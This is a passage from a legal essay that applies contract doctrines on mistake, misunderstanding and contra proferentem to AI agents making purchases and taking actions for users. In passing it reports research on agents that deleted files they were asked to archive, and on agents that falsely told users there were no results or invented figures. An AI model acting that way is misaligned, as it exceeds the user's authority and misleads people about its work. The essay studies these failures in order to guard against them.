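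The two rules seldom conflict, because they apply to different pairs of people. If a human agent reasonably buys model A, the principal has a contract with the seller for model A, even though she meant model B. Section 20 matters to the purchase only if the buyer's side and the seller understood the order differently. Product codes make this less likely, but a quantity can still be ambiguous. A seller that packs its chairs in pairs might take "20" to mean 20 cartons and ship 40 chairs. If the website didn't specify chairs or cartons, and neither side had reason to know the other's meaning, there would be no contract, even if the agent had understood its user correctly.

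Before an agent acts, section 20 is the better model, because treating the instruction as unresolved costs only the time it takes to ask.

### Shared false beliefs

For mutual mistakes, section 152 of the Restatement has four requirements:

1. Both parties were mistaken about a fact when they made the contract.
2. The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which they made it.
3. It had a material effect on the agreed exchange.
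4. The party who wants to escape does not bear the risk of the mistake.

If all four are met, the contract is voidable, so the party harmed by the mistake can cancel or keep it. A misunderstanding, by contrast, may mean that no contract was ever formed.

Section 154 lists three ways a party can bear the risk. The contract may put it on him. He may have known that his knowledge of the facts was limited but treated it as enough, which lawyers call conscious ignorance. Or a court may put the risk on him because that is "reasonable in the circumstances".

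Epstein and Eastes (2019) argue in *"Don't Have a Cow" . . . Or the Restatement (Second)* that nearly everything depends on who bears the risk. They doubt that the importance of the mistake decides many cases, since people rarely pay for a lawsuit over a trivial one. The contract is voidable in all six of the Restatement's examples under section 152, and the mistaken party is still bound in all six under section 154. In *Lenawee County Board of Health v. Messerly*, a 1982 Michigan case, a couple bought a small apartment building, and neither they nor the sellers knew that its septic system was illegal and defective. Sewage came out of the ground and the county condemned the property. The mistake was basic, but the buyers lost because they had taken on the risk by agreeing to accept the building "in its present condition".

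Conscious ignorance is harder to apply. In the Restatement's example, one party proposes a clause that would let whoever is harmed by a serious error in a surveyor's report cancel the contract. The other party refuses, and the first signs anyway, clearly knowing the risk. But Andrew Kull, a law professor quoted by Epstein and Eastes, points out that everyone who makes a contract knows that his information is imperfect. If that ordinary awareness counted as conscious ignorance, nobody could escape a contract for mistake.

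### The cow and the stone

Two old American cases show how hard it is to draw the line. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (Michigan Supreme Court, 1887), a banker, Sherwood, agreed to buy a cow, Rose 2d of Aberlone, from the Walkers, who bred cattle. The price was 5½ cents a pound, or $75.35 in total. The Walkers believed she was barren, in which case she was worth no more than $80. A cow that could breed was worth at least $750. Before Sherwood could collect her, the Walkers learned that she was probably pregnant and refused to hand her over.

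The majority held that the Walkers could cancel the sale if both sides had believed Rose was barren. Rose was the animal the buyer had picked out, but the majority reasoned that "a barren cow is substantially a different creature than a breeding one". The dissenting judge thought the buyer had hoped all along to breed from Rose, and that each side had taken its chances. The court sent the case back for a new trial, where the jury found for the buyer, so the sale stood.

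In *Wood v. Boynton* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 1885), a woman showed a jeweler a yellowish stone. She said she had heard it was a topaz, and he said it might be. He offered her a dollar, which she refused. Later she needed money, so she went back and took the dollar. The stone was a rough diamond worth about $700. She offered the jeweler $1.10 to have it back, but he refused. The court let him keep it because neither of them had known what it was, and she had chosen to sell it without finding out.

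Lawyers commonly explain *Wood* as a case of conscious ignorance, but this doesn't clearly distinguish it from *Sherwood*. The Walkers had told their buyer that the cattle were "in all probability" sterile, which suggests they knew they weren't sure. A court applying section 154 today might well hold that they took the risk. Kull offers a simpler explanation, that both courts left the property where it was when the mistake came to light, Rose with the Walkers and the diamond with the jeweler.

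### Instructions that presuppose something false

Suppose a user writes, "Delete the old customer database. We have last night's backup." The backup failed, and the file is empty. Her meaning is clear, and an agent that deletes the database does exactly what she said. But her belief that the backup works is a basic assumption, because she gives it as her reason for thinking the deletion is safe. The mistake has a material effect, since she would lose every record.

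She can accept the risk by writing, "Delete it even if the backup failed." She might also write, "I haven't checked the backup, but go ahead." Between a buyer and a seller, the second instruction would probably count as conscious ignorance, and she would bear the loss. But her own agent gains nothing by making her bear it. If the agent can open the file in a second, it should do so and tell her what it finds.

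An agent that could open the backup and doesn't is in much the same position as the woman with the stone. Kull's objection applies here too, because an agent can't check every fact that an instruction takes for granted. It should start with the facts that make an irreversible step safe. Once it has found the empty file, only the user is mistaken, and it no longer has her permission to delete anything, because under the test in section 3.09 of the agency Restatement it should conclude that she would not agree to the deletion.

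The false assumption about the discontinued chair is less dangerous than the one about the empty backup, because the agent can't place the order and has to notice that something is wrong, whereas the deletion goes through without an error. Agents sometimes miss even obvious false assumptions. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that had to find a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago". Although YouTube dates from 2005, the agent sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling. Newer models may well do better, but *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks for which a necessary capability was missing, and still found limits in their ability to recognize that the tasks were impossible.

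### Stop and report

A simple rule for these cases is that the agent should stop and tell the user what is wrong rather than substitute its own plan. Once she knows there is no backup, she may want to make a new one, keep the old database, or find out why the backups are failing. The rule also matches section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's agency Restatement, which sets out a duty to act only within actual authority. Agents also have a poor record when they change the goal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 76 of them, the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive or rename.

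The rule shouldn't make an agent give up too early. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) counts a task as unsolvable only if something necessary is missing and the agent can't recover it with the information and tools it has. If the usual seller has stopped stocking model B but another approved shop has 20 at the same price, the agent can still get the user what she asked for by buying there. A different chair would not be what she asked for, so the agent should ask before substituting one unless she would obviously agree.

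The agent's report can also be wrong. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied data services that return an empty result, with no error message, when an agent searches with a term they don't recognize. In one case the agents tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service filed the records under "it". Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agents tried another term in only 11 of those, and the new term never helped. Most of the answers were suitably cautious, but 41% wrongly told the user there was nothing to find, and 12% contained an invented figure. So "I found no backup from last night in the main backup folder" is a much better report than "There is no backup", because the user may know that the backups moved to another folder last week.

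### When stopping is costly

In *Bartlett v. Sparkman* (Supreme Court of Missouri, 1888), a man whose wife was sick sent his brother to fetch a Dr. McCowen. The brother couldn't get him, so he engaged a Dr. Bartlett. When Bartlett arrived, the husband told him the trouble was over and later refused to pay the $10 fee. The trial judge ruled against the doctor, but the higher court sent the case back for a jury to decide. The point of the errand was to get a physician, and going back for new instructions would have meant a fourteen-mile ride.

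The case only moderately supports letting human agents improvise. The court also thought the husband had practically accepted the arrangement, because he sent Bartlett away without objecting that nobody had authorized him. The substitute may not have been a good one either, since the brother testified that the doctor had acted drunk.

Other statements of the rule are stricter. Under Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013), a human agent may depart from his instructions if doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there isn't time to reach her. The textbook account in Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* limits him to what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss, in circumstances nobody foresaw.

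This exception can apply even to an AI agent that can send a message in a second, because it depends on how long the user takes to answer. Suppose she has asked the agent to rent 20 model A chairs for a conference that opens tomorrow at eight. The rental firm has run out of them and stops taking orders in ten minutes, and she is on a plane. The agent can reserve similar chairs with free cancellation and tell her at once what it has done. The case would be much harder if the only substitutes were nonrefundable and cost five times as much, because she might prefer to let people stand.

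Stopping can also do damage when a job is half finished. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records to a new server that everyone thought was empty, and it finds another department's files there. If the agent just stops, the shop may be unable to take orders all night. The agent should switch the shop back to the old server and then report. Switching back is technically the agent's own plan, but it only restores what the user had before, and she can still choose what to do next.

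### What a court can undo

The comparison with contract law is weakest on remedies. A court that finds a mutual mistake can rescind the contract, which means canceling it and having each side return what it received. This works for a cow or a diamond because somebody still has it. When an agent deletes the only copy of a database, nobody has the records to give back. If it emails a wrong price to 3,000 customers, it can send them a correction, but they will already have read the first message.

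Some agent software can do something like rescission. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets an agent return to an earlier state when it comes to believe that its approach rests on a wrong assumption. The agent keeps a note of what it learned. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a harness can always cut an agent's own context back to an earlier point, but whether it can restore the outside world depends on what the agent did there. A search changes nothing, while some actions have no remedy, or no practical one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

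Even when a purchase can be undone, the user may have no legal right to undo it. If the agent misread her and ordered model A, the seller made no mistake, so section 152 doesn't apply. She has to rely on the seller's returns policy and pay the $540 fee.

Before acting, an agent therefore has to do much of what a court can do afterwards. It can test the backup by restoring a few records. It can also rename the old database and block access to it, then delete it after 30 days if nobody has needed it. If someone discovers on the second day that the backup is empty, the user will still have her records.

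## Unilateral mistake: errors the other side knows or should know about

When a seller accidentally lists a $420 chair at $4.20, only the seller is mistaken, and lawyers call this a unilateral mistake. Courts are less willing to undo a contract for this than for a mistake both sides shared, because the buyer has usually done nothing wrong and may have made plans around the deal. A buyer who saw the error and kept quiet has a much weaker claim to protection.

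### Section 153 and the mispriced Jaguar

Section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts sets out when a party can void a contract because of a mistake that only it made. As with mutual mistake, the mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect, and the mistaken party must not bear the risk of it. It must also be true either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (grossly unfair) or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

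Stern and Greenwood apply the section to a shopping agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. A French hotel has no reason to question an ordinary booking. If the agent adds a note that the guest is coming for the conference in Paris, Texas, the hotel arguably has reason to know of the mistake, at least if somebody reads the note. Stern and Greenwood leave that question open. They also ask whether customers accept the risk of such errors simply by using software with a reputation for making them.

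The first Restatement allowed relief only if the other party knew of the mistake or caused it. *Unilateral Mistake*, a law review article, attributes this strictness to the objective theory, under which one party's private error shouldn't matter. The Supreme Court of California took the more generous view in *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001). Brian Donovan saw a Lexus dealer's ad in a local newspaper for a 1995 Jaguar at $25,995. The dealer had meant to advertise a 1994 Jaguar at that price and wanted $37,995 for the newer car, but the newspaper mixed up the two and nobody at the dealership checked the final proof. Donovan test-drove the car and offered to pay the advertised price, then sued when the dealer refused to sell.

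The court held that the two had made a contract. California law forbids car dealers to refuse to sell at an advertised price, so a reader could fairly take the advertisement as an offer. The trial judge had found that Donovan didn't know of the error, so the dealer could cancel only if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The court adopted that ground as California law and let the dealer cancel. The price was 32% too low. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and would have lost more than $9,000, while Donovan, who had only made a trip to the showroom, would have gained $12,000. The dealer had also admitted the mistake at once and offered to pay for Donovan's fuel and time.

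Donovan argued that a careless dealer should bear the risk of its own misprints. The court replied that ordinary carelessness isn't enough to shift that risk to the dealer, because most mistakes involve some carelessness. His theory would force a dealer who overlooked a misprint to sell a $75,000 car for $75. Two judges dissented, mainly because the dealer had never asked to cancel on this ground and neither side had presented evidence about unconscionability. That makes the case an unreliable guide to how large an error has to be. The same court had once released a contractor from a bid that was only about 7% too low.

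The reasoning about risk is relevant to Stern and Greenwood's second question. If a dealer can rely on a newspaper's proofreaders without accepting the risk of every misprint, a user can arguably rely on an agent without accepting the risk of every error it makes. She will often be worse off than the dealer, though, because he found the mistake before handing over the car.

### From oats to hare skins

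English courts look first at what the mistake was about. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), which the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses at length, a farmer gave a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of oats, and the trainer agreed to buy. The trainer wanted old oats and refused to complete the purchase because these were new. The jury found for the trainer, but the appeal judges ordered a new trial because the jury might have misunderstood what the farmer had to know. The farmer would lose only if he knew the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats, and knowing that the trainer thought the oats were old was not enough.

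So a seller who knows that a buyer has misunderstood the terms must speak up, but he may stay silent about a mistake the buyer has made on his own about the goods. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a claim over a ship's delay after its employee had used the wrong date for the unloading. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms.

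In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the mistake concerned a term of the contract, the price. A London firm had been negotiating to sell 30,000 Argentine hare skins to Hartog, a Belgian buyer. They had always discussed prices per piece, as the trade generally did, but the firm's written offer gave prices per pound. A skin weighed about a third of a pound, so the offer priced the best skins at roughly 3 pence each, down from 10 pence in the firm's previous quotation. Hartog accepted and agreed a resale on the same day. When the firm refused to deliver, he sued and lost. The judge was satisfied that anyone who knew the trade must have realized there was a mistake, and that Hartog did realize it.

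The judge found actual knowledge of the error, so he did not need to decide what happens to a buyer who should have noticed it but did not. Later courts have disagreed on that point.

| Rule | What the mistake must concern | What the other party must have known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 153, first ground | A basic assumption | Nothing, if enforcement would be unconscionable | The mistaken party can cancel |
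| Section 153, second ground | A basic assumption | He had reason to know, or caused the mistake | The mistaken party can cancel |
| English common law | A term | He knew, or perhaps ought to have known | No contract |
| Singapore, common law | A fundamental term | He knew | No contract |
| Singapore, equity | A fundamental term, perhaps more | He ought to have known, and acted unconscionably | The mistaken party can ask a court to cancel |

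The difference between "knew" and "ought to have known" is smaller in practice than it looks in the table. Judges rarely have direct evidence of what someone knew, so they infer it from what a reasonable person would have noticed, and they treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them. The cases share a rule that a party may not take advantage of an error in the terms if it knows about the error or could hardly have missed it.

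### The user's slip

Suppose the user's firm has 20 employees and has always bought 20 chairs at a time, but she types "200". The agent has the same kinds of evidence that defeated Hartog's claim: earlier dealings that used a different figure, a normal level of demand, and a total that makes little sense. If the agent orders 200 chairs, it has processed every word correctly but has not understood the instruction, because a reasonable reader with those records would doubt that she meant 200.

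The agent should be more forthcoming than the law requires of a seller. The farmer in *Smith v Hughes* was selling to the trainer, so he could keep quiet about the trainer's false belief, but the agent works for the user. If she really means 200 because she thinks the new office has 200 desks, but the floor plan in her files shows 20, the agent should tell her that too.

An agent can notice a slip without knowing what the author meant. The likeliest correction here is 20, but the firm may have just leased a much larger building. Even in *Hartog*, where the intended unit was obvious, the judge didn't rewrite the contract to use the price per piece. The agent should hold the order and ask. It can silently correct a slip when there is only one possible correction and a wrong guess would do no harm, such as "Mian Street" for Main Street in a search for nearby shops.

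If the agent does order 200, contract law may not help the user. A seller who receives a large order from an existing customer will probably assume that her business is growing rather than suspect a mistake. The order also isn't unconscionable in the way the Jaguar's price was, since she would receive $36,000 worth of chairs for $36,000. The seller gets only a bigger sale, rather than the windfall it would get from a mistake in the price. Unless a statute lets her undo an input error, she will probably have to return the 180 extra chairs and pay a restocking fee of $4,860.

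### The seller's slip

Suppose the agent finds model B listed at $4.20. Its records show the old order at $420, so it has reason to know that someone has probably misplaced a decimal point. If it buys, an American seller could very likely cancel under section 153, and an English seller would argue that there was never a contract. In either case, the user could wait two weeks for chairs that never arrive.

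The agent serves her better by reporting the price as a probable error and offering to check it with the seller. If the seller checks the listing and confirms the price, there is no longer a mistake and she can have her 20 chairs for $84. If she tells the agent to buy quickly before anyone notices, she is asking it to do what Hartog did, and the agent should tell her that a court probably wouldn't uphold the sale. Its duty of loyalty doesn't oblige it to pursue a gain she has no right to keep.

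But an agent that treated every low price as an error would be useless for shopping. At $340, model B would be 19% cheaper than before, which is an ordinary discount. Donovan had seen similar Jaguars for $8,000 to $10,000 more, but the car's high mileage, worn tires and apparent rust plausibly explained the difference, and a salesman had told him that a Lexus dealer might undercut a Jaguar dealer. A clearance sale or a discontinued line could similarly explain a chair at half price, but only something unusual could explain one at 1% of its usual price.

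### Quoine v B2C2

In the older cases, people read the offers and could notice the errors, but in *Quoine v B2C2*, software made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price without anyone watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the main market maker there, which means that it kept trading active by constantly offering to buy and sell. B2C2, a smaller market maker, traded through software designed almost entirely by its director Maxime Boonen. The software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run without any prices to start from, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017 an ether cost about 0.04 bitcoin. The trades came about in four steps:

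1. On April 13 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its own trading program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders.
2. Over the next six days the remaining orders on the exchange ran down.
3. On April 19 the exchange's software calculated, from the few orders left, that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
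4. B2C2's software had too few orders to work from and used its fallback price. Its offers became the cheapest ones left.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing a term in Quoine's conditions that made filled orders irreversible.

The court ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim, four to one. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, accepted that the programs had formed contracts even though no human knew the terms in advance. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input. They had no knowledge, so the judges looked at what their programmers knew. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone who was mistaken would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They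 also considered anything he or B2C2 learned between then and the trades.

On the evidence, he had not planned to profit from errors. He chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he reduced it twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He learned of Quoine's technical problems only after the trades. The majority also thought the customers had made no mistake about the terms. Their software bought at the best available price, as designed, and their actual error was to assume that the exchange would work properly. By contrast, a provider who built an agent to look for misplaced decimal points and buy before anyone corrected them would probably fail the majority's test.

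Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the customers had not misunderstood a term, but he would have let them cancel the trades under the more flexible rules of equity. In his view, the majority's approach required Boonen to have foreseen either these particular trades or that every trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. Lord Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", would instead have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. There was unusually good evidence of this, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

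The majority answered that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades. They also reasoned that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and that a judge should not add one for them. This argument has some force, since other traders need to know which deals will stand. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges. But Lord Mance's remedy allowed for that problem, because a court applying equity can refuse to cancel a contract if doing so would hurt an innocent third party. His argument seems stronger to me on these facts, as B2C2 had not shown that returning the bitcoin would leave it worse off than before the trades.

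### An agent that notices the error

The majority's test depends on the software being deterministic. The trial judge said the law might need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own". An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same listing each time. More importantly, nobody has programmed its response to a chair priced at $4.20. The provider's engineers never thought about chairs, and the user wrote a one-sentence instruction. If a court considered only whether the engineers or the user knew of the mistake, it would usually find that they didn't, and users could keep almost any absurd bargain their agents came across. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal scholars whom the majority quotes, had warned that automated trading might fall outside the doctrine altogether. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the general kind of mistake. That reply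 works for someone who sets an extreme price, but much less well for the makers of a general-purpose agent.

Suppose the agent writes in its log, just before it pays, "Last price $420, now $4.20. Probably a typing error." The judges in *Quoine* had no such evidence from the moment of the transaction. A court could treat what the agent recorded as the user's own knowledge, much as agency law usually treats a principal as knowing what her human agent learns on the job. Whether English judges would do so is unsettled. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, note that unilateral mistake is hard to apply to autonomous systems because it requires attributing knowledge to a party who did not have it.

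A rule based on what the agent recorded would also favor agents that keep no notes. A company whose agent wrote "probably a typing error" would lose the chairs, while a competitor whose agent wrote nothing might keep them. The "reason to know" test avoids this because it depends on the information the agent had, not on what it wrote down. Lord Mance's test is similar but assumes that the trader knows everything that happened. Even the narrower "reason to know" test might well have changed the result in *Quoine*. B2C2's software could detect that the exchange had almost no orders left, and the company had connections to 15 exchanges, where it could have checked the market price.

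So the majority's rule can still work for programs that follow fixed instructions, but it fits poorly with an agent that can compare a price with last year's invoice.

### Ooi's proposal

Ooi (2019), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, proposes a simpler rule, under which a user is bound even when the software produces something unintended, unless the other party "has knowledge of the mistake". He would extend the objective theory so that people who use contracting software agree in advance to accept the contracts it makes within set limits. He rejects the theory that software is a mere tool, because it would hold users to every malfunction, and the theory that software is a legal agent, because software lacks the characteristics of one.

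This allocates the risk sensibly, because the seller can't inspect the user's agent, while the user chose it and can restrict it. So the seller can rely on an order for the wrong model, but if the agent orders 20 chairs and pays for 200, the seller has to refund the difference. How the user and her provider should divide any remaining loss is a separate question.

The proposal has two weak points. One is the word "knowledge", which raises the same difficulty as *Quoine* when both sides use software. In a summary for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Ooi words the exception more broadly, so that it applies when the other party "objectively has reason to believe" that there has been a material error. This wording is much better for AI agents because it doesn't require showing that a person knew of the error at the time.

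The other weak point is the set limits. A trading program has numerical limits, but a user who writes one sentence may have set none, and she can hardly have agreed in advance to every possible price. Even if she set a limit of $5,000, the seller can't see it and should still be able to rely on a normal-looking order for $8,400. A private limit is better evidence of what she allowed her agent to do than of what she agreed with the seller.

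### The UNCITRAL provision

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), offers a similar exception in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't escape this merely because the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on the action if two conditions are met:

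- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Under the second condition, the broader of Ooi's two wordings applies. But Article 8 is optional even for countries that adopt the rest of the law, and the parties can agree to exclude it. A term like Quoine's, which made filled orders irreversible, might exclude it.

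Article 8 also leaves open the hardest question in *Quoine*. The two customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price. Whether B2C2 should have known this depends on whether a court looks at Boonen's position when he wrote the program, the staff's position on the night of the trades, or the information the software had. UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind that would have had courts look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

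According to the commission's guide, Article 8 doesn't cover a person's own input errors, such as a wrong keystroke in an order on a website. If an agent receives the instruction "20" and orders 200, the user can invoke the article, provided the seller should have realized she didn't expect such an order. If she typed "200" herself, she probably can't, although the seller receives the same order in both cases. She might argue that she reasonably expected a capable agent to question the number. That argument is stronger if the provider advertised an agent that catches such slips, but she would still have to show that the seller had reason to know something was wrong.

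## Contra proferentem: reading unclear words against their author

Sometimes two readings are equally reasonable, neither party had reason to notice the problem, and no further evidence helps. Courts then read the ambiguity against the party who supplied the words, a rule called contra proferentem (Latin for "against the one who puts forward"). If an insurer's policy covers "storm damage" without making clear whether that includes flooding, the insurer may well have to pay for flood damage.

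### A last resort

The American Law Institute put the rule in section 206 of its contracts Restatement. A court may use it only to choose "among the reasonable meanings" of a term, so a party can't use it to defend a far-fetched reading. The rule works against the party who "supplies the words or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". A landlord who downloads a lease from a trade association therefore counts as its author, even though he wrote none of it.

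New York courts should turn to the rule only after every other aid to interpretation has failed, according to *Construction Against The Draftsman*, a guide to the state's practice. They apply it mainly to standard forms and to ambiguous offers, reading such an offer as the accepting party understood it. The rule should not control a contract that both sides negotiated.

When two readings are equally plausible, the result can also be that there is no contract, as with the two ships named Peerless. But the cotton traders each had a ship in mind, while most people who sign a standard form have never thought about the unclear clause, so they and the company haven't misunderstood each other. And canceling an insurance policy after a flood would leave the customer with a refund of her premiums but no payment for the damage.

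### Lamps Plus v. Varela

The US Supreme Court considered what the rule can prove in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). In 2016 a hacker tricked a Lamps Plus employee into handing over tax information on about 1,300 workers. Someone then filed a false tax return in the name of one of them, Frank Varela, who sued the company on behalf of the group. The arbitration agreement he had signed when he took the job didn't make clear whether workers could arbitrate as a group. A federal appeals court applied California's version of contra proferentem and read the agreement against Lamps Plus, which had drafted it.

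The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can't make a company arbitrate with a group unless the company agreed to do so. A court can't use contra proferentem to establish that agreement, because the rule applies only when courts can't determine what the parties intended. According to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the court, the majority saw the rule as a matter of "public policy" and also feared that it would undermine individual arbitration. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that California applies the rule to all contracts alike and that federal law leaves such rules to the states.

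The decision concerns arbitration, and states still use the rule elsewhere, but the majority's description of the rule holds generally. If a union had drafted the same clause, the appeals court would have had to read it the other way, even if everyone's intentions were the same. Who drafted a clause can be slight evidence of intent, since a company with lawyers could easily have written a ban on group claims if it wanted one. But a court should weigh that with the other evidence before applying the rule as a last resort.

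### The consumer versions

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993) gives consumers a firmer rule. Traders must write their terms in plain, intelligible language, and where there is doubt about a term, "the interpretation most favourable to the consumer shall prevail". Section 69 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, published as *Contract terms that may have different meanings* (2017), applies the same rule to contract terms and to "consumer notices", such as a refund sign on a shop's till.

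Both laws make an exception when a regulator or consumer group asks a court to ban a term. Otherwise a trader could defend a vague clause by pointing to the reading that is best for customers, then keep showing the clause to customers who would assume it had the worst one.

The UK rule depends on who the parties are, not on who wrote the words. The CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026), guidance from Britain's consumer regulator, explains that this part of the Act covers even terms a consumer negotiated individually. Read literally, section 69 would favor a consumer even if she wrote the unclear term herself.

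Neither law would help the user who orders 20 chairs for her firm, because she isn't buying as a consumer, so she could use only the general rule. A consumer is an individual acting outside her trade or business, or in the UK "wholly or mainly" outside it. In the CMA's example, someone who buys a kettle for her home is still a consumer if she also uses it while working there one day a week. By the same reasoning, a user whose agent buys one desk chair for her flat would probably be a consumer too.

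### Why the author should lose

One justification is that a company that dictates a contract's wording should, in fairness, bear the risk that it is unclear. Varela could sign the agreement or look for another job, but he couldn't rewrite it. This justification is weaker when both sides negotiated the wording, which fits the New York practice.

Another reason for the rule is that it encourages clear drafting. A company may use a form 100,000 times, so an extra hour of a lawyer's work costs almost nothing per customer, while a customer would spend that hour on a single contract. The incentive is imperfect, because a company may keep a confusing clause once courts have settled its meaning, which lawyers will then understand but customers still won't. *Lamps Plus* reverses the incentive for arbitration agreements, because an employer that leaves it unclear whether group claims are allowed now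 gets individual arbitration, which is usually what it wants.

The economic justification comes from Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who introduced the penalty default in a 1989 article on incomplete contracts. Most default rules give the parties what they would probably have agreed on. A penalty default gives at least one of them something it would not have wanted, so that it has a reason to speak up beforehand. Their main example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The carrier did not have to pay for the lost profits, because it had no reason to foresee them. A miller who wants to be covered for lost profits must therefore tell the carrier about them in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

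Contra proferentem can work in the same way. An insurer knows what its policy excludes, and most customers don't. If unclear exclusions fail in court, the insurer has a reason to explain them. Eric Posner, another law professor, doubts that contract law contains any real penalty defaults, and the rule in *Hadley* may be what most millers and carriers would choose anyway. Even so, the disclosure argument is useful here because it applies to whoever knows something the other side doesn't, while the drafting argument applies to whoever can easily write clearly. An insurer is both, but when an AI agent acts, these may be different people.

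### Who wrote what the agent relies on

An agent works from several texts by different authors and writes some of its own. For each text, the table shows which party unclear words should be read against in a dispute with the user, under each justification for contra proferentem.

| Text | Author | Fairness | Clear drafting | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service and general rules | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
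| Settings | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| One-off request from a consumer | User | Provider | User, but weakly | Depends on who can see the ambiguity |
| Plan, summary or question | Agent, as part of the provider's product | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The terms of service are an ordinary standard form. Suppose a provider promises that its agent will ask before any "large purchase", and the agent then spends $400 of a consumer's money without asking. If $400 could reasonably count as large, the provider should lose the argument. The provider would also take a risk by writing into its terms that its own interpretation always prevails, since the European Union lists a trader's "exclusive right to interpret any term" among the terms that courts may regard as unfair.

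The provider's general rules for the model need different treatment when they protect other people. If an agent read all unclear safety rules against the provider, it would allow whatever a user could plausibly argue for. The people those rules protect had no part in writing them, but would be harmed by their ambiguity.

A deployer may give its agent unclear settings that the other side never sees. Suppose a chair shop runs an agent on its website with the setting "accept returns within 30 days". The shop means 30 days from the order, but the agent tells a customer she has 30 days from delivery. She can't rely on a setting she never read, so a court would start with what the agent told her. If the shop then blames the provider, the justifications for contra proferentem conflict. The shop chose the vague words and could easily have fixed them, but the provider knows much more about how its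 model reads such settings and probably offered its contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

### A casual request

If section 206 were applied mechanically, it would count against a user who writes "same as last time", because she supplied the words. This would mainly help a provider that wanted to avoid paying for the wrong chairs.

That result is hard to justify as fair when the user is a consumer. She didn't impose her words on anyone, though she had all the drafting power in the sense that she could have typed anything. The provider designed the product, set its terms, and invited her to write one-line requests, and its agent could have asked what she meant.

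The drafting argument is a little stronger, because users would write more carefully if vagueness cost them money. But most requests are used only once, while the effort of perfecting a form is spread over thousands of transactions. If a user had to draft her request as carefully as a lawyer would, she might as well order the chairs herself. The argument fits a firm's standing instructions much better. If a purchasing department's agent follows the same file of rules for 500 orders a year, it is worth spending an hour to clarify the file.

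Penalty defaults favor the user here, because the agent has seen both orders and should speak first, and a penalty on the provider would encourage this. Like the miller, the user has information the other side lacks, since only she knows which chair she wants. But the miller knew that his mill was standing idle, whereas she has never heard of her colleague's order, so she doesn't know that her words are unclear and has no reason to clarify them. If she knew about both orders and the agent's records showed only one, the same argument would count against her.

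The milder rule in *Ireland v Livingston* suits a casual request better than contra proferentem. It protects a human agent's reasonable reading of an unclear order without requiring the court to look for the meaning least favorable to the principal.

### An unclear confirmation question

Suppose the agent asks before buying, "Reorder the chairs as before?" The user answers yes, with model B in mind, and the agent orders model A. The provider may point to her answer as proof that she approved the purchase.

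The agent took "as before" from her own request, so it is arguable who supplied the words. The other half of section 206 is more helpful, because the question as a whole "proceeds" from the provider's product. The agent also had both orders in front of it, and she didn't. Under the New York treatment of ambiguous offers, her reasonable understanding should also prevail, because the agent proposed something unclear and she accepted it. So her answer should not count as approval of model A. Whether the provider must then pay for the mistake is a separate matter and depends partly on the liability limits in its terms.

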